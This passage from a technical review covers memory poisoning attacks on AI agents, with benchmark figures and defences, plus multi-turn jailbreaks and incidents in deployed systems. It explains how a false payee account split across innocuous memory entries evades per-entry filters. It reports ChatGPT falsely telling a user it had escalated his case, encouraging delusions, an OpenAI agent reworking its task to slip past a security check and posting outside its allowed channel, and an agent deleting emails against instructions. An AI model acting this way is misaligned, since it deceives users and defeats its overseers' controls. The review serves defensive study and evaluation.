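The other *MemPoison*, by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 1,227 cases, each run once with a false memory and once without it. Across ten models with no defence, agents gave the correct answer in 94.4 percent of clean runs and the attacker's answer in 62.6 percent of poisoned ones.

The benchmark includes attacks that use one false entry, spread false content over several entries, or stay inactive until a particular occasion, such as the monthly report. The table shows how often agents gave the attacker's answer under different defences.

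| Defence | One false entry | Several entries | Inactive until an occasion | Correct answers in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The check before saving removed about 89 percent of the successful single-entry attacks but only 56 percent of those spread over several entries. To see why, suppose the assistant reads three pages on different days. From the first it learns that the supplier has two bank accounts, from the second that one of them processes payments faster, and from the third the number of the faster account. Each statement could be true and none tells the assistant to do anything, but together they lead the assistant to send the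 next payment to the stranger.

A screen that examines entries one at a time and accepts any that are harmless by themselves must accept all three. If it rejected the third, it would also reject the same sentence from a supplier that really had changed banks. To avoid both errors, it would have to consider each new entry together with what is already in memory and with requests the user might make later.

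Gao and colleagues measure this kind of interaction by removing entries and recording how much the reply changes. Let Δᵢ be the change when entry i is removed, and Δᵢⱼ the change when i and j are removed together. The interaction is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

A complete change counts as 1. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one or both stops it, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are copies and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing but removing both stops the attack, so Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A tester who removed one entry at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy mattered. This mistake is a real danger in systems where false entries multiply.

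Attacks that use several entries succeed only if the search returns all the parts together. With defences at the writing stage, 39 percent of these attacks got into memory but failed because the search missed a part. This probably explains why preferring reliable sources at retrieval worked so well against them and hardly at all against attacks that use a single entry.

### Defences and their cost

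The simplest defence is an instruction not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve the wording of such an instruction. It reduced the rate at which models saved memories about how to reply from 99.8 to 1.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 95.0 to 6.2 percent for Kimi K2.6. When the researchers adapted the attack to the new instruction, the rates rose to 15.2 and 64.6 percent. Models with this instruction still saved memories when users directly asked them to, but this is a narrow test of usefulness, since a user may also want an assistant to remember a genuine change of address from a supplier's letter.

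Torres and colleagues screen entries both before saving and at retrieval, in a system called AM-Sentry. In the middle of its three saving policies, a language model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its origin (o), how far the information can be trusted (r), how much it resembles an instruction (t) and its future usefulness (u). A program then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o)

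and saves the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. By the published scoring guide, an instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the system rejects it. The stranger's account number would fare better. As contact information it has t = 0.1, so V is only 0.08. If the judge considers it essential for future payments but gives it no trust, U is 0.6, and the system saves it. This policy is much better at stopping commands than at stopping false facts.

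The strictest policy also checks whether an entry could redirect communications, can be verified by anyone, or contradicts other memories. It admitted about 15 percent of attacks on average with three of the models, but 77 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the longer checklist poorly. At retrieval, a second screen removes irrelevant entries, unverifiable claims from untrusted sources, and instructions unless their source is trusted. With both screens, the attack success rate fell from about 60 percent without a defence to below 12 percent for the three models and 20 percent for Llama.

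Usefulness fell only slightly. For agents using A-Mem, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models under the stricter settings. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry, and the results for Kimi K2.6 show how much such knowledge can matter. The retrieval screen also depends on correct source labels. The user's 500-euro limit is an instruction, so the screen might discard it if a merge removed the record that it came from the user.

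Filtering out unusual text does more harm to an agent's ordinary performance. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to reject entries with improbable wording. Tightening the threshold from loosest to strictest cut their attack's success rate from 88 to 40 percent, but it also cut correct answers to ordinary questions from 86 to 71 percent, because the filter removed harmless memories too. In the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, a standard version of this filter lowered correct answers in runs without attacks from 94 to 61 percent and barely reduced the success of attacks.

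Detectors built for prompt injection, where outside text contains hidden commands, miss many attacks on memory. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, and the best caught 68 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It caught 84 percent of attacks with recognisable patterns and 43 percent of those written as ordinary information. Torres and colleagues tested the same method with a different model, and it caught 85 percent of emails that gave orders but only 6 percent of those that politely stated false facts.

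If every memory entry records its source, a program can restrict how untrusted entries are used without judging whether they sound suspicious. For example, it can let them inform an answer but never fill in the account field of a payment. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking provenance but do not measure its effect. The closest measured defence is the preference for reliable sources in the table above, which hardly affected single false entries. However, that defence changed what the search returned and did not forbid particular uses. Source labels must also survive when entries are merged, and attackers must not be able to forge them, as happened with the inserted line in the bank logs.

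Asking the user to confirm the account, as in Motwani's set-up, could catch a false account number that every filter has missed. The attack studies in this section do not measure this defence. Measuring it would require counting how many legitimate payments it interrupts and how many false accounts real users approve.

### Memory that weakens safety without an attacker

Some agents save what worked on past tasks and retrieve it for similar ones. Researchers call them self-evolving agents, even when the underlying model never changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and store the strategies it had learned. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Its success rate on those requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, so in about a quarter of cases it neither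 refused nor succeeded.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In one example, a customer-service agent has a history in which refunds led to good ratings, and it begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. The researchers wrote the histories for their main test of this effect themselves, so the test shows that agents will follow such a pattern but doesn't measure how often one arises naturally.

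Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models on three safety benchmarks before and after the agents built up memories from harmless tasks. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. On harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the increases are small enough to be chance, but it is hard to explain by chance why all 21 rates rose.

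Retrieved memories also make the prompt longer, so the researchers replaced them with extra system instructions of the same length. In a second version of the experiment, where memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o's rate was 37 percent at the start, 51 percent with memories and 38 percent with the replacement text. This rules out length as the main cause but doesn't show which feature of the memories matters, because the replacement contained no examples of completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues argue that the memories record how to act and almost never when to stop, which would fit the evidence that models copy patterns from their context.

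Part of the increase reflects better performance rather than a greater willingness to do harm. The researchers examined cases in which a memory turned a safe result into an unsafe one. For Claude on household tasks, the memory mainly corrected the format of the output in 39 percent of these cases, which allowed a harmful task that had previously failed to succeed. On browser tasks, the share was 9 percent.

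Storing refusals as well as successes largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often. Removing old entries is also risky. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that keeps the memories most helpful for everyday tasks may gradually delete safety rules, which are rarely relevant to a typical request. The assistant's 500-euro limit could be deleted this way, since almost none of the user's requests involve large payments.

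### Building a memory test

To test the payee rule, an evaluator runs a session in which the assistant reads the false account number, then other sessions to create a delay, then a session in which the user asks for the payment. The assistant should start with several weeks of ordinary memories, including the supplier's real account number. The evaluator saves a copy of this state, starts every run from it, and keeps the user's other messages the same in each version of the test.

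| Version | What differs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The web page contains the stranger's account number | Shows how often the assistant pays the stranger |
| Matched run | The same page without the number | Shows what the assistant does without the false entry |
| Entry removed | The evaluator deletes the entry and all its copies just before the payment | Shows whether the stored entry caused the payment |
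| Genuine change | The user reports a new account number for the supplier | Shows whether a defence also blocks true updates |

In the matched run, the assistant has never seen the stranger's account number, so it can't pay the stranger. The run is still needed to show whether the assistant can pay the invoice at all. If it completes only half of the payments there, a low rate of payments to the stranger may reflect incompetence. For other kinds of harm, the matched run also provides a baseline. If an assistant exceeds the spending limit in 9 percent of matched runs and 12 percent of runs with a false memory, only the 3-point difference could be due to the memory. Comparing the two versions is a practical way to approximate the independence rule in the section on temporal logic. The evaluator has to repeat each version many times, since two runs may also differ by chance.

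The delay should vary, for example 1, 10 or 30 sessions. Some of these sessions should mention the supplier, since related material is most likely to make the system merge or copy entries. Calendar time matters only if the system deletes or ranks entries by age, in which case the evaluator can move the simulated clock forward.

The evaluator checks whether the false number is in memory after the first session, then checks before the payment whether the search returned it. If a model rarely stores false entries, few runs can be used to study the later stages, so the evaluator can plant the entry directly, as in the sleeper study. The evaluator should report those results separately from the runs in which the assistant saved the number itself.

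The same design works without an attacker. Two copies of the assistant complete the same fifty harmless tasks, one with memory switched on and one with it switched off, and then receive the same risky request. A third copy receives the request along with neutral text of the same length as the retrieved memories, so the evaluator can separate the effect of the memories' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

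## What deployed systems have shown

In deployed products, users and agents build up the interaction history themselves, sometimes over weeks, whereas researchers chose its contents in the experiments so far. These histories can be longer and stranger than anything a tester would write. But companies hold most of the records, so outsiders learn about failures mainly from company statements, lawsuits, donated chat logs and users' own accounts.

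### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or after how many turns.

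The post also describes a problem that isn't visible in any single conversation. If a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another, the right reply in the second depends on what the user said in the first. OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in such cases.

OpenAI made the statement as Maria and Matt Raine sued it over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who killed himself in April 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the lawsuit alleges that over several months ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods, helped him write a letter and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing. Its admission concerns long conversations in general and does not establish that length caused any particular reply to Adam.

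OpenAI later reported, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 was over 95 percent reliable even in longer, more difficult conversations. A user's risk depends on whether that rate applies to single replies or whole conversations. If each reply is 95 percent reliable and failures are independent, a conversation with ten risky moments has only about a 60 percent chance of passing without a failure.

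### A conversation of a million words

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

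Adler analyzed part of the conversation with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, applies these percentages to all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but they come from the sample.

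The percentages describe a very agreeable chatbot, but they do not show drift because they do not compare early messages with late ones. There is also no baseline from ordinary conversations, where a classifier for agreement might flag many harmless replies.

A different finding needs no baseline. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. As Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, recounts, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had done so and that human reviewers would look at the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. A simple temporal rule covers this failure:

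□(claim → ◆escalate)

Whenever the assistant claims to have escalated a conversation, the trace must already contain the escalation. A labeler has to recognise the claim but not judge whether Brooks's mathematics was sound. ChatGPT had no tool for escalating conversations, so every such claim broke the rule.

Brooks eventually broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. The fresh context may have helped, but so may the different model or any doubts he already had when he consulted it. Adler recommends that companies encourage users to start new chats. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

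One case can show that such a conversation is possible in a commercial product and that existing classifiers could have flagged it. Counting more cases doesn't show how common they are. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 cases, while *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300. Both numbers depend on who came forward, and neither comes with a count of people who had similar conversations without being harmed.

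### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled each message for 28 behaviors, and it found that the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9 percent of the time.

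Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The analysis adjusts for a message's relative position in the conversation, such as halfway through, so the result mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. It doesn't show that these messages prolong conversations, because people who grow attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and keep talking.

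Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper mostly reports that the chatbots encouraged violence in one third of cases, but in one place it gives 17 percent. The lower figure is probably a mistake, since 16.7 percent is the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

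The researchers checked every message that the labeler had flagged for these two topics and rejected 51 of the 133 flagged as violent. They did not check all the unflagged messages, so they may have missed some cases. The labeler also had only the three preceding messages as context, so it could miss replies that are harmful only because of something much earlier in the conversation. Because every participant had reported harm, the study cannot show whether the same behaviors are less common in the logs of people who came to no harm.

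### Replaying real histories to newer models

The logs are also useful for testing newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, the tested model wrote a reply and an LLM judge scored it. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript, so the user's later messages were never responses to the tested model.

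| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Claims of a personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers tested it again. One reason is that they chose excerpts in which the chatbot had shown the behavior, so even the same model should show it less often on a second attempt. The original product may also have given the model stored memories or instructions that the replay lacked. Comparing newer models with the original replies therefore exaggerates their improvement. The second GPT-4o column is a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 still does far better than that baseline, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse, with delusional content in 64.1 percent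 of its replies.

The researchers also tested the effect of length by adding earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Some of this rise could reflect differences between conversations long enough to supply 350 earlier messages and shorter ones. In a separate analysis that adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the behavior, an additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies and lowered the rate of discouraging harm, each by about 4 percentage points. Imitation of earlier bad replies is therefore unlikely to fully explain the effect. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm.

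These tests access the models through a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the chat apps people use, and it compares the apps with the programming interface in 20-turn conversations. The difference matters for history-dependent rules because an app may add memory from other conversations.

### Safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In the notation for deadlines, the intended rule is roughly

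□((request ∧ ◆[0, d] danger) → careful)

If a user shows signs of danger and then, within a period d, makes a request that could contribute to harm, the agent must reply carefully, for example by withholding details or guiding the user towards help.

OpenAI combined the summaries with new training and tested the result on simulated conversations designed to be difficult. It reported how much the rate of safe replies improved but not the rates themselves. An improvement of 50 percent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. No rate can exceed 100 percent, so each improvement limits how high the earlier rate could have been. For a 50 percent improvement, the earlier rate was at most about 67 percent (100 ÷ 1.5).

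| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

If these are relative improvements in the safe-reply rate, then before the update ChatGPT failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of the self-harm tests that used a single long conversation. The failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because the test cases were deliberately hard. The figures also don't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the training. Testing the same model with and without the summaries would show how much the summaries contribute.

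OpenAI also rated the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contain a small error, or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The second would be much worse, because a false note about a user's intentions could affect several later conversations.

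### Remembering danger and respecting privacy

A longer period d lets ChatGPT connect warning signs that are weeks apart, but it also means storing a painful disclosure for longer and possibly treating someone as at risk after a crisis has passed. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to write a summary and how long to use it, but its announcement does not give the value of d.

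Because serious danger is rare, even an accurate detector would create many notes about people who are not in danger. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are at serious risk, and the detector identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would write notes about 900 people at risk and 9,990 who are not, such as a novelist discussing a character's suicide. A wrong note would do the novelist little harm if the company only made its replies more cautious, but much more if it sent the police.

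OpenAI's policy in August 2025 already included a limit of this kind. Human reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the company did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. This limit matters more when notes carry over between conversations, because users may confide less if they expect a disclosure to affect later ones. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. That suggests the summaries reduce quality little, if at all, but it doesn't measure whether users accept having them stored.

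### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives the clearest company account of history-dependent failures in an agent. It describes a model, used internally and designed to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

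In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, and it posted them there instead, despite a restriction on outside access. This resembles a breach of the limit rule, since the model exceeded the limit because of a document, without the user's permission.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security check blocked its first attempt, it rearranged the work so that the check wouldn't detect what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The agent that reveals a password in two halves follows the same pattern. Here the model stated its purpose in its messages and reasoning, which would have helped a monitor that read them. A model that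 didn't write down its purpose would be harder to catch.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and reports that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory and can pause the session and ask the user to look at it.

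To test the safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model in them. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity, but it published no counts. It cautions that a replay may not reproduce the original behavior, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Repeated runs without the new safeguards would show how often the behavior recurs. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so success on them is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. Setting some incidents aside during development would provide a better test.

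The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The possible damage may have been small, but a rating for a safety test should reflect what the agent tried to do, since the next such command might not time out.

OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. Outsiders can't tell how reassuring this is without knowing the number and length of the sessions.

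### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails even though she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part of it. The blogger Simon Willison quotes her explanation that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

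The same workflow had run in a test inbox for weeks. If Yue's explanation is right, more trials there would not have exposed the failure, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The email experiment by Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions.

The explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. She had tried to remove all instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed something. The agent also continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop. Those messages came after the original instruction, so the loss of that instruction doesn't explain why they had no effect. The program may not have passed them to the model while a chain of tool calls was running, or the model may have received them and carried on. The full trace, including the summary and the exact input to each model call, would settle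 this.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to influence what commercial assistants remember. The links were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise a page and remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

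All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves. The developer of one tool for making such buttons told de Wet (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026) that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive. Still, a user who wants a summary has not necessarily agreed to a lasting change in the assistant's recommendations.

The method also exposes a weakness in provenance labels. The company writes the text, but it reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A system that assigns the highest trust level to user messages would store the text at that level. To avoid this, the program would have to record that the text came from a link and ask the user before saving anything from it.

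Microsoft counted attempts, and its report does not show how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the text or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors. Its count does show that companies attempt such manipulation in practice, which the laboratory studies could not show.

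### Getting rates from real use

A company could report how often incidents like these occur without publishing any conversations. It would report how many conversations reach 10, 50 or 200 turns, how often a classifier flags a reply at each length, and how often people agree with the classifier on random samples of flagged and unflagged replies. The last figure is essential because, when violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real violations even if the classifier seldom raises them.

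Even accurate rates would not show that length causes failures, since people in distress may have longer conversations. A company can test a new safeguard, however, by releasing it to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with a control group of users who don't have it yet. Deliberately withholding a safeguard from people at risk would be hard to justify, but a gradual release makes some users wait anyway.

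Outside researchers also need a way to check what companies report. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. The longest histories would be the most useful for studying history-dependent failures, but they are the hardest to anonymise. For the replay study, eight people reviewed the short excerpts by hand to remove identifying details, and the researchers judged that it was not feasible to anonymise the longer contexts reliably. A company could instead run an outside researcher's classifier on its own servers and release only the counts, though someone independent would still have to read some conversations to check the labels.

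## Comparing single-turn tests with multi-turn tests

Two assistants can reply identically to every possible first message and still reply differently to every later one. Suppose one refuses a harmful request at any point in a conversation, while the other refuses it in the first message but grants it from the second message on. Both score 100 percent on a single-turn evaluation, however many prompts the tester tries. A single-turn test observes the agent loop's policy, π(· | x, τ), only where the history τ is empty, so the results don't constrain what the policy does after any nonempty history.

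To draw conclusions about later turns, a tester needs a further assumption. For example, if the share of safe replies sₜ falls by at most δ with each turn, then

sₜ ≥ s₁ − δ(t − 1)

But estimating δ takes multi-turn data. Salmani and Lewis measured falls of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points per reply early in their conversations. With δ that large, even a perfect first-turn score stops guaranteeing anything somewhere between turns 11 and 14. Longer tests have the same limit, since a 50-turn test guarantees nothing about turn 51.

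Real models are less arbitrary than the two assistants, because the same parameters produce the first reply and the fiftieth. How well early replies predict later ones therefore has to be measured. A single-turn failure is more informative than a pass, because it proves that the model can break the rule.

### Scores that developers publish

Anthropic reports both kinds of test in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. In the single-turn tests, it measures the share of harmful or risky requests that the model answers without facilitating harm. For the multi-turn tests, its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

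The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), and its summary of the Claude Haiku 5.5 tests (October 2026). "API" means the model as developers access it, with no added instructions. "App" means claude.ai, where the model receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

| Model and subject | Setting | Single-turn: safe replies | Multi-turn: appropriate throughout |
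|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, child safety | API | 100% | 86% (± 4) |
| Opus 5, child safety | App | 100% | 99% (± 2) |
| Opus 5, suicide and self-harm | API | 99.28% | 69% (± 9) |
| Opus 5, suicide and self-harm | App | 100% | 90% (± 9) |
| Fable 5.1, child safety | API | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Fable 5.1, child safety | App | 99.98% | 100% |
| Haiku 5.5, election integrity | API | 100% | 99% |
| Haiku 5.5, election integrity | App | 100% | 98% |

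The gap ranges from nothing to about 30 points, so models with near-perfect single-turn scores can perform very differently in conversation. Single-turn scores are also a poor guide to which model does better in conversation. Among the five models in the July results on suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos 5 had the highest single-turn score on the API (99.67 percent) and the lowest multi-turn score (54 percent). Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest single-turn score and the second-highest multi-turn score. The margins of error on the multi-turn scores are 9 to 14 points, so the reversal may be due to chance, but a buyer would still have no good reason to expect better conversations from a model with a higher single-turn score.

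Single-turn tests can also miss most of a safeguard's benefit. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 scored 0.7 points higher in the app than on the API in the single-turn test, and 21 points higher in the multi-turn test. A team that saw only the single-turn result might conclude that the app's standing instructions were hardly worth having. The instructions don't help everywhere. On election integrity, the older Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately in 93 percent of conversations on the API but only 87 percent in the app.

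### Why the gap does not measure the effect of history

The single-turn column gives the share of replies that are appropriate, while the multi-turn column gives the share of conversations in which every reply is appropriate. Suppose a conversation contains ten replies, each as safe as Opus 5's single-turn replies on suicide and self-harm, and failures are independent. Then about 93 percent of conversations (0.9928¹⁰) would pass. Under these assumptions, counting whole conversations accounts for about 6 of the 30 points between the single-turn rate of 99.28 percent and the multi-turn rate of 69 percent.

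The conversation history could explain the rest, but the test items differ too. The simulated user follows a plan to steer the model towards harm, while a single-turn prompt contains one request. The grading standards also differ. A reply can avoid facilitating self-harm and still be inappropriate, for instance by encouraging a user's fears about seeking help. Each subject has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores across subjects, so the table doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer on child safety than on self-harm.

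Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to match single-turn and multi-turn items more closely in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations of 2 to 6 turns, each designed to obtain one of 2,665 kinds of harmful content. They had another model, ADV-LLM, write single-turn attacks with the same aims. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks did worst, they report an increase in success of up to 44.8 percent with six turns.

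This comparison holds the aim fixed but changes the writer of the attack as well as the number of turns. The researchers had trained their own generators over several rounds and kept only scripts that succeeded often enough against a panel of models. Unless the single-turn attacks were selected as strictly, part of the multi-turn advantage comes from better attacks. Choosing the five categories with the lowest single-turn scores also exaggerates the increase, because some of those scores were probably low by chance.

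### More history or more attempts?

Researchers disagree about why multi-turn attacks succeed so often. Some think the history itself weakens the model's safeguards, because a model that has accepted a premise or given part of an answer becomes less likely to refuse the rest. Others think a conversation mainly gives the attacker more attempts, or lets the attacker build up content that would have worked in a single message.

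An attack can look powerful just because it gets many attempts. If each of fifty independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed 92 percent of the time, even though the agent's replies have not become less safe from one attempt to the next.

Song and colleagues measured this by running the same scripts up to ten times. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6 percent of the scripts succeeded against a small DeepSeek model on one attempt, 66.5 percent within five and 77.9 percent within ten. The number of turns in each script stayed the same, so only the extra attempts can explain the rise. If every script had a 26.6 percent chance on each attempt, about 95 percent would have succeeded within ten. The actual figure is lower because some scripts almost never work on this model, while others work often.

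*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks under equal conditions, using 159 harmful requests. Crescendo, for example, begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while X-Teaming uses several models to plan and revise a conversation. In a generous setting, each attack followed its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. A strict setting allowed 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The researchers also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

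| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 50 exchanges, three judges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

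Crescendo ranks last in the first column and second in the last column. Foot-in-the-Door's reported success rate is high mostly because the judge is lenient, and ActorBreaker succeeds less than half as often when it has fewer exchanges. Published success rates for different attacks can therefore differ by tens of percentage points for reasons unrelated to how the model handles a long history.

Still, with a small budget and strict judging, X-Teaming succeeded on 25 percent of requests and Crescendo on 18 percent, so these attacks can work without many attempts. These results don't show that history matters, because Zhang and colleagues compare multi-turn attacks only with each other. A limit of ten exchanges may also shorten the conversation, so the drop from 50 to 10 could reflect less history as well as fewer attempts.

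The two strongest attacks under strict conditions are also the only ones in which the attacker reads the model's latest reply before writing each message. The other three use messages planned in advance. An attacker who learns from a refusal can write a better next message even if the exchange is no longer in the model's context. This advantage comes from the attacker's memory, but researchers studying multi-turn attacks easily mistake it for an effect of the history in the model's context.

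The judge model is another source of error. Llama Guard counted 83.3 percent of first attempts against the DeepSeek model as successful, three times the share that GPT-4o-mini counted as judge. When Song and colleagues checked a sample by hand, people agreed with Llama Guard on 77 percent of the DeepSeek replies and with the GPT judge on 13 percent. But Llama Guard also flagged 60 percent of the replies that people considered harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini's replies, people agreed more often with the GPT judge. Researchers should therefore check a judge against human ratings separately for each model tested.

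### When history makes a model safer

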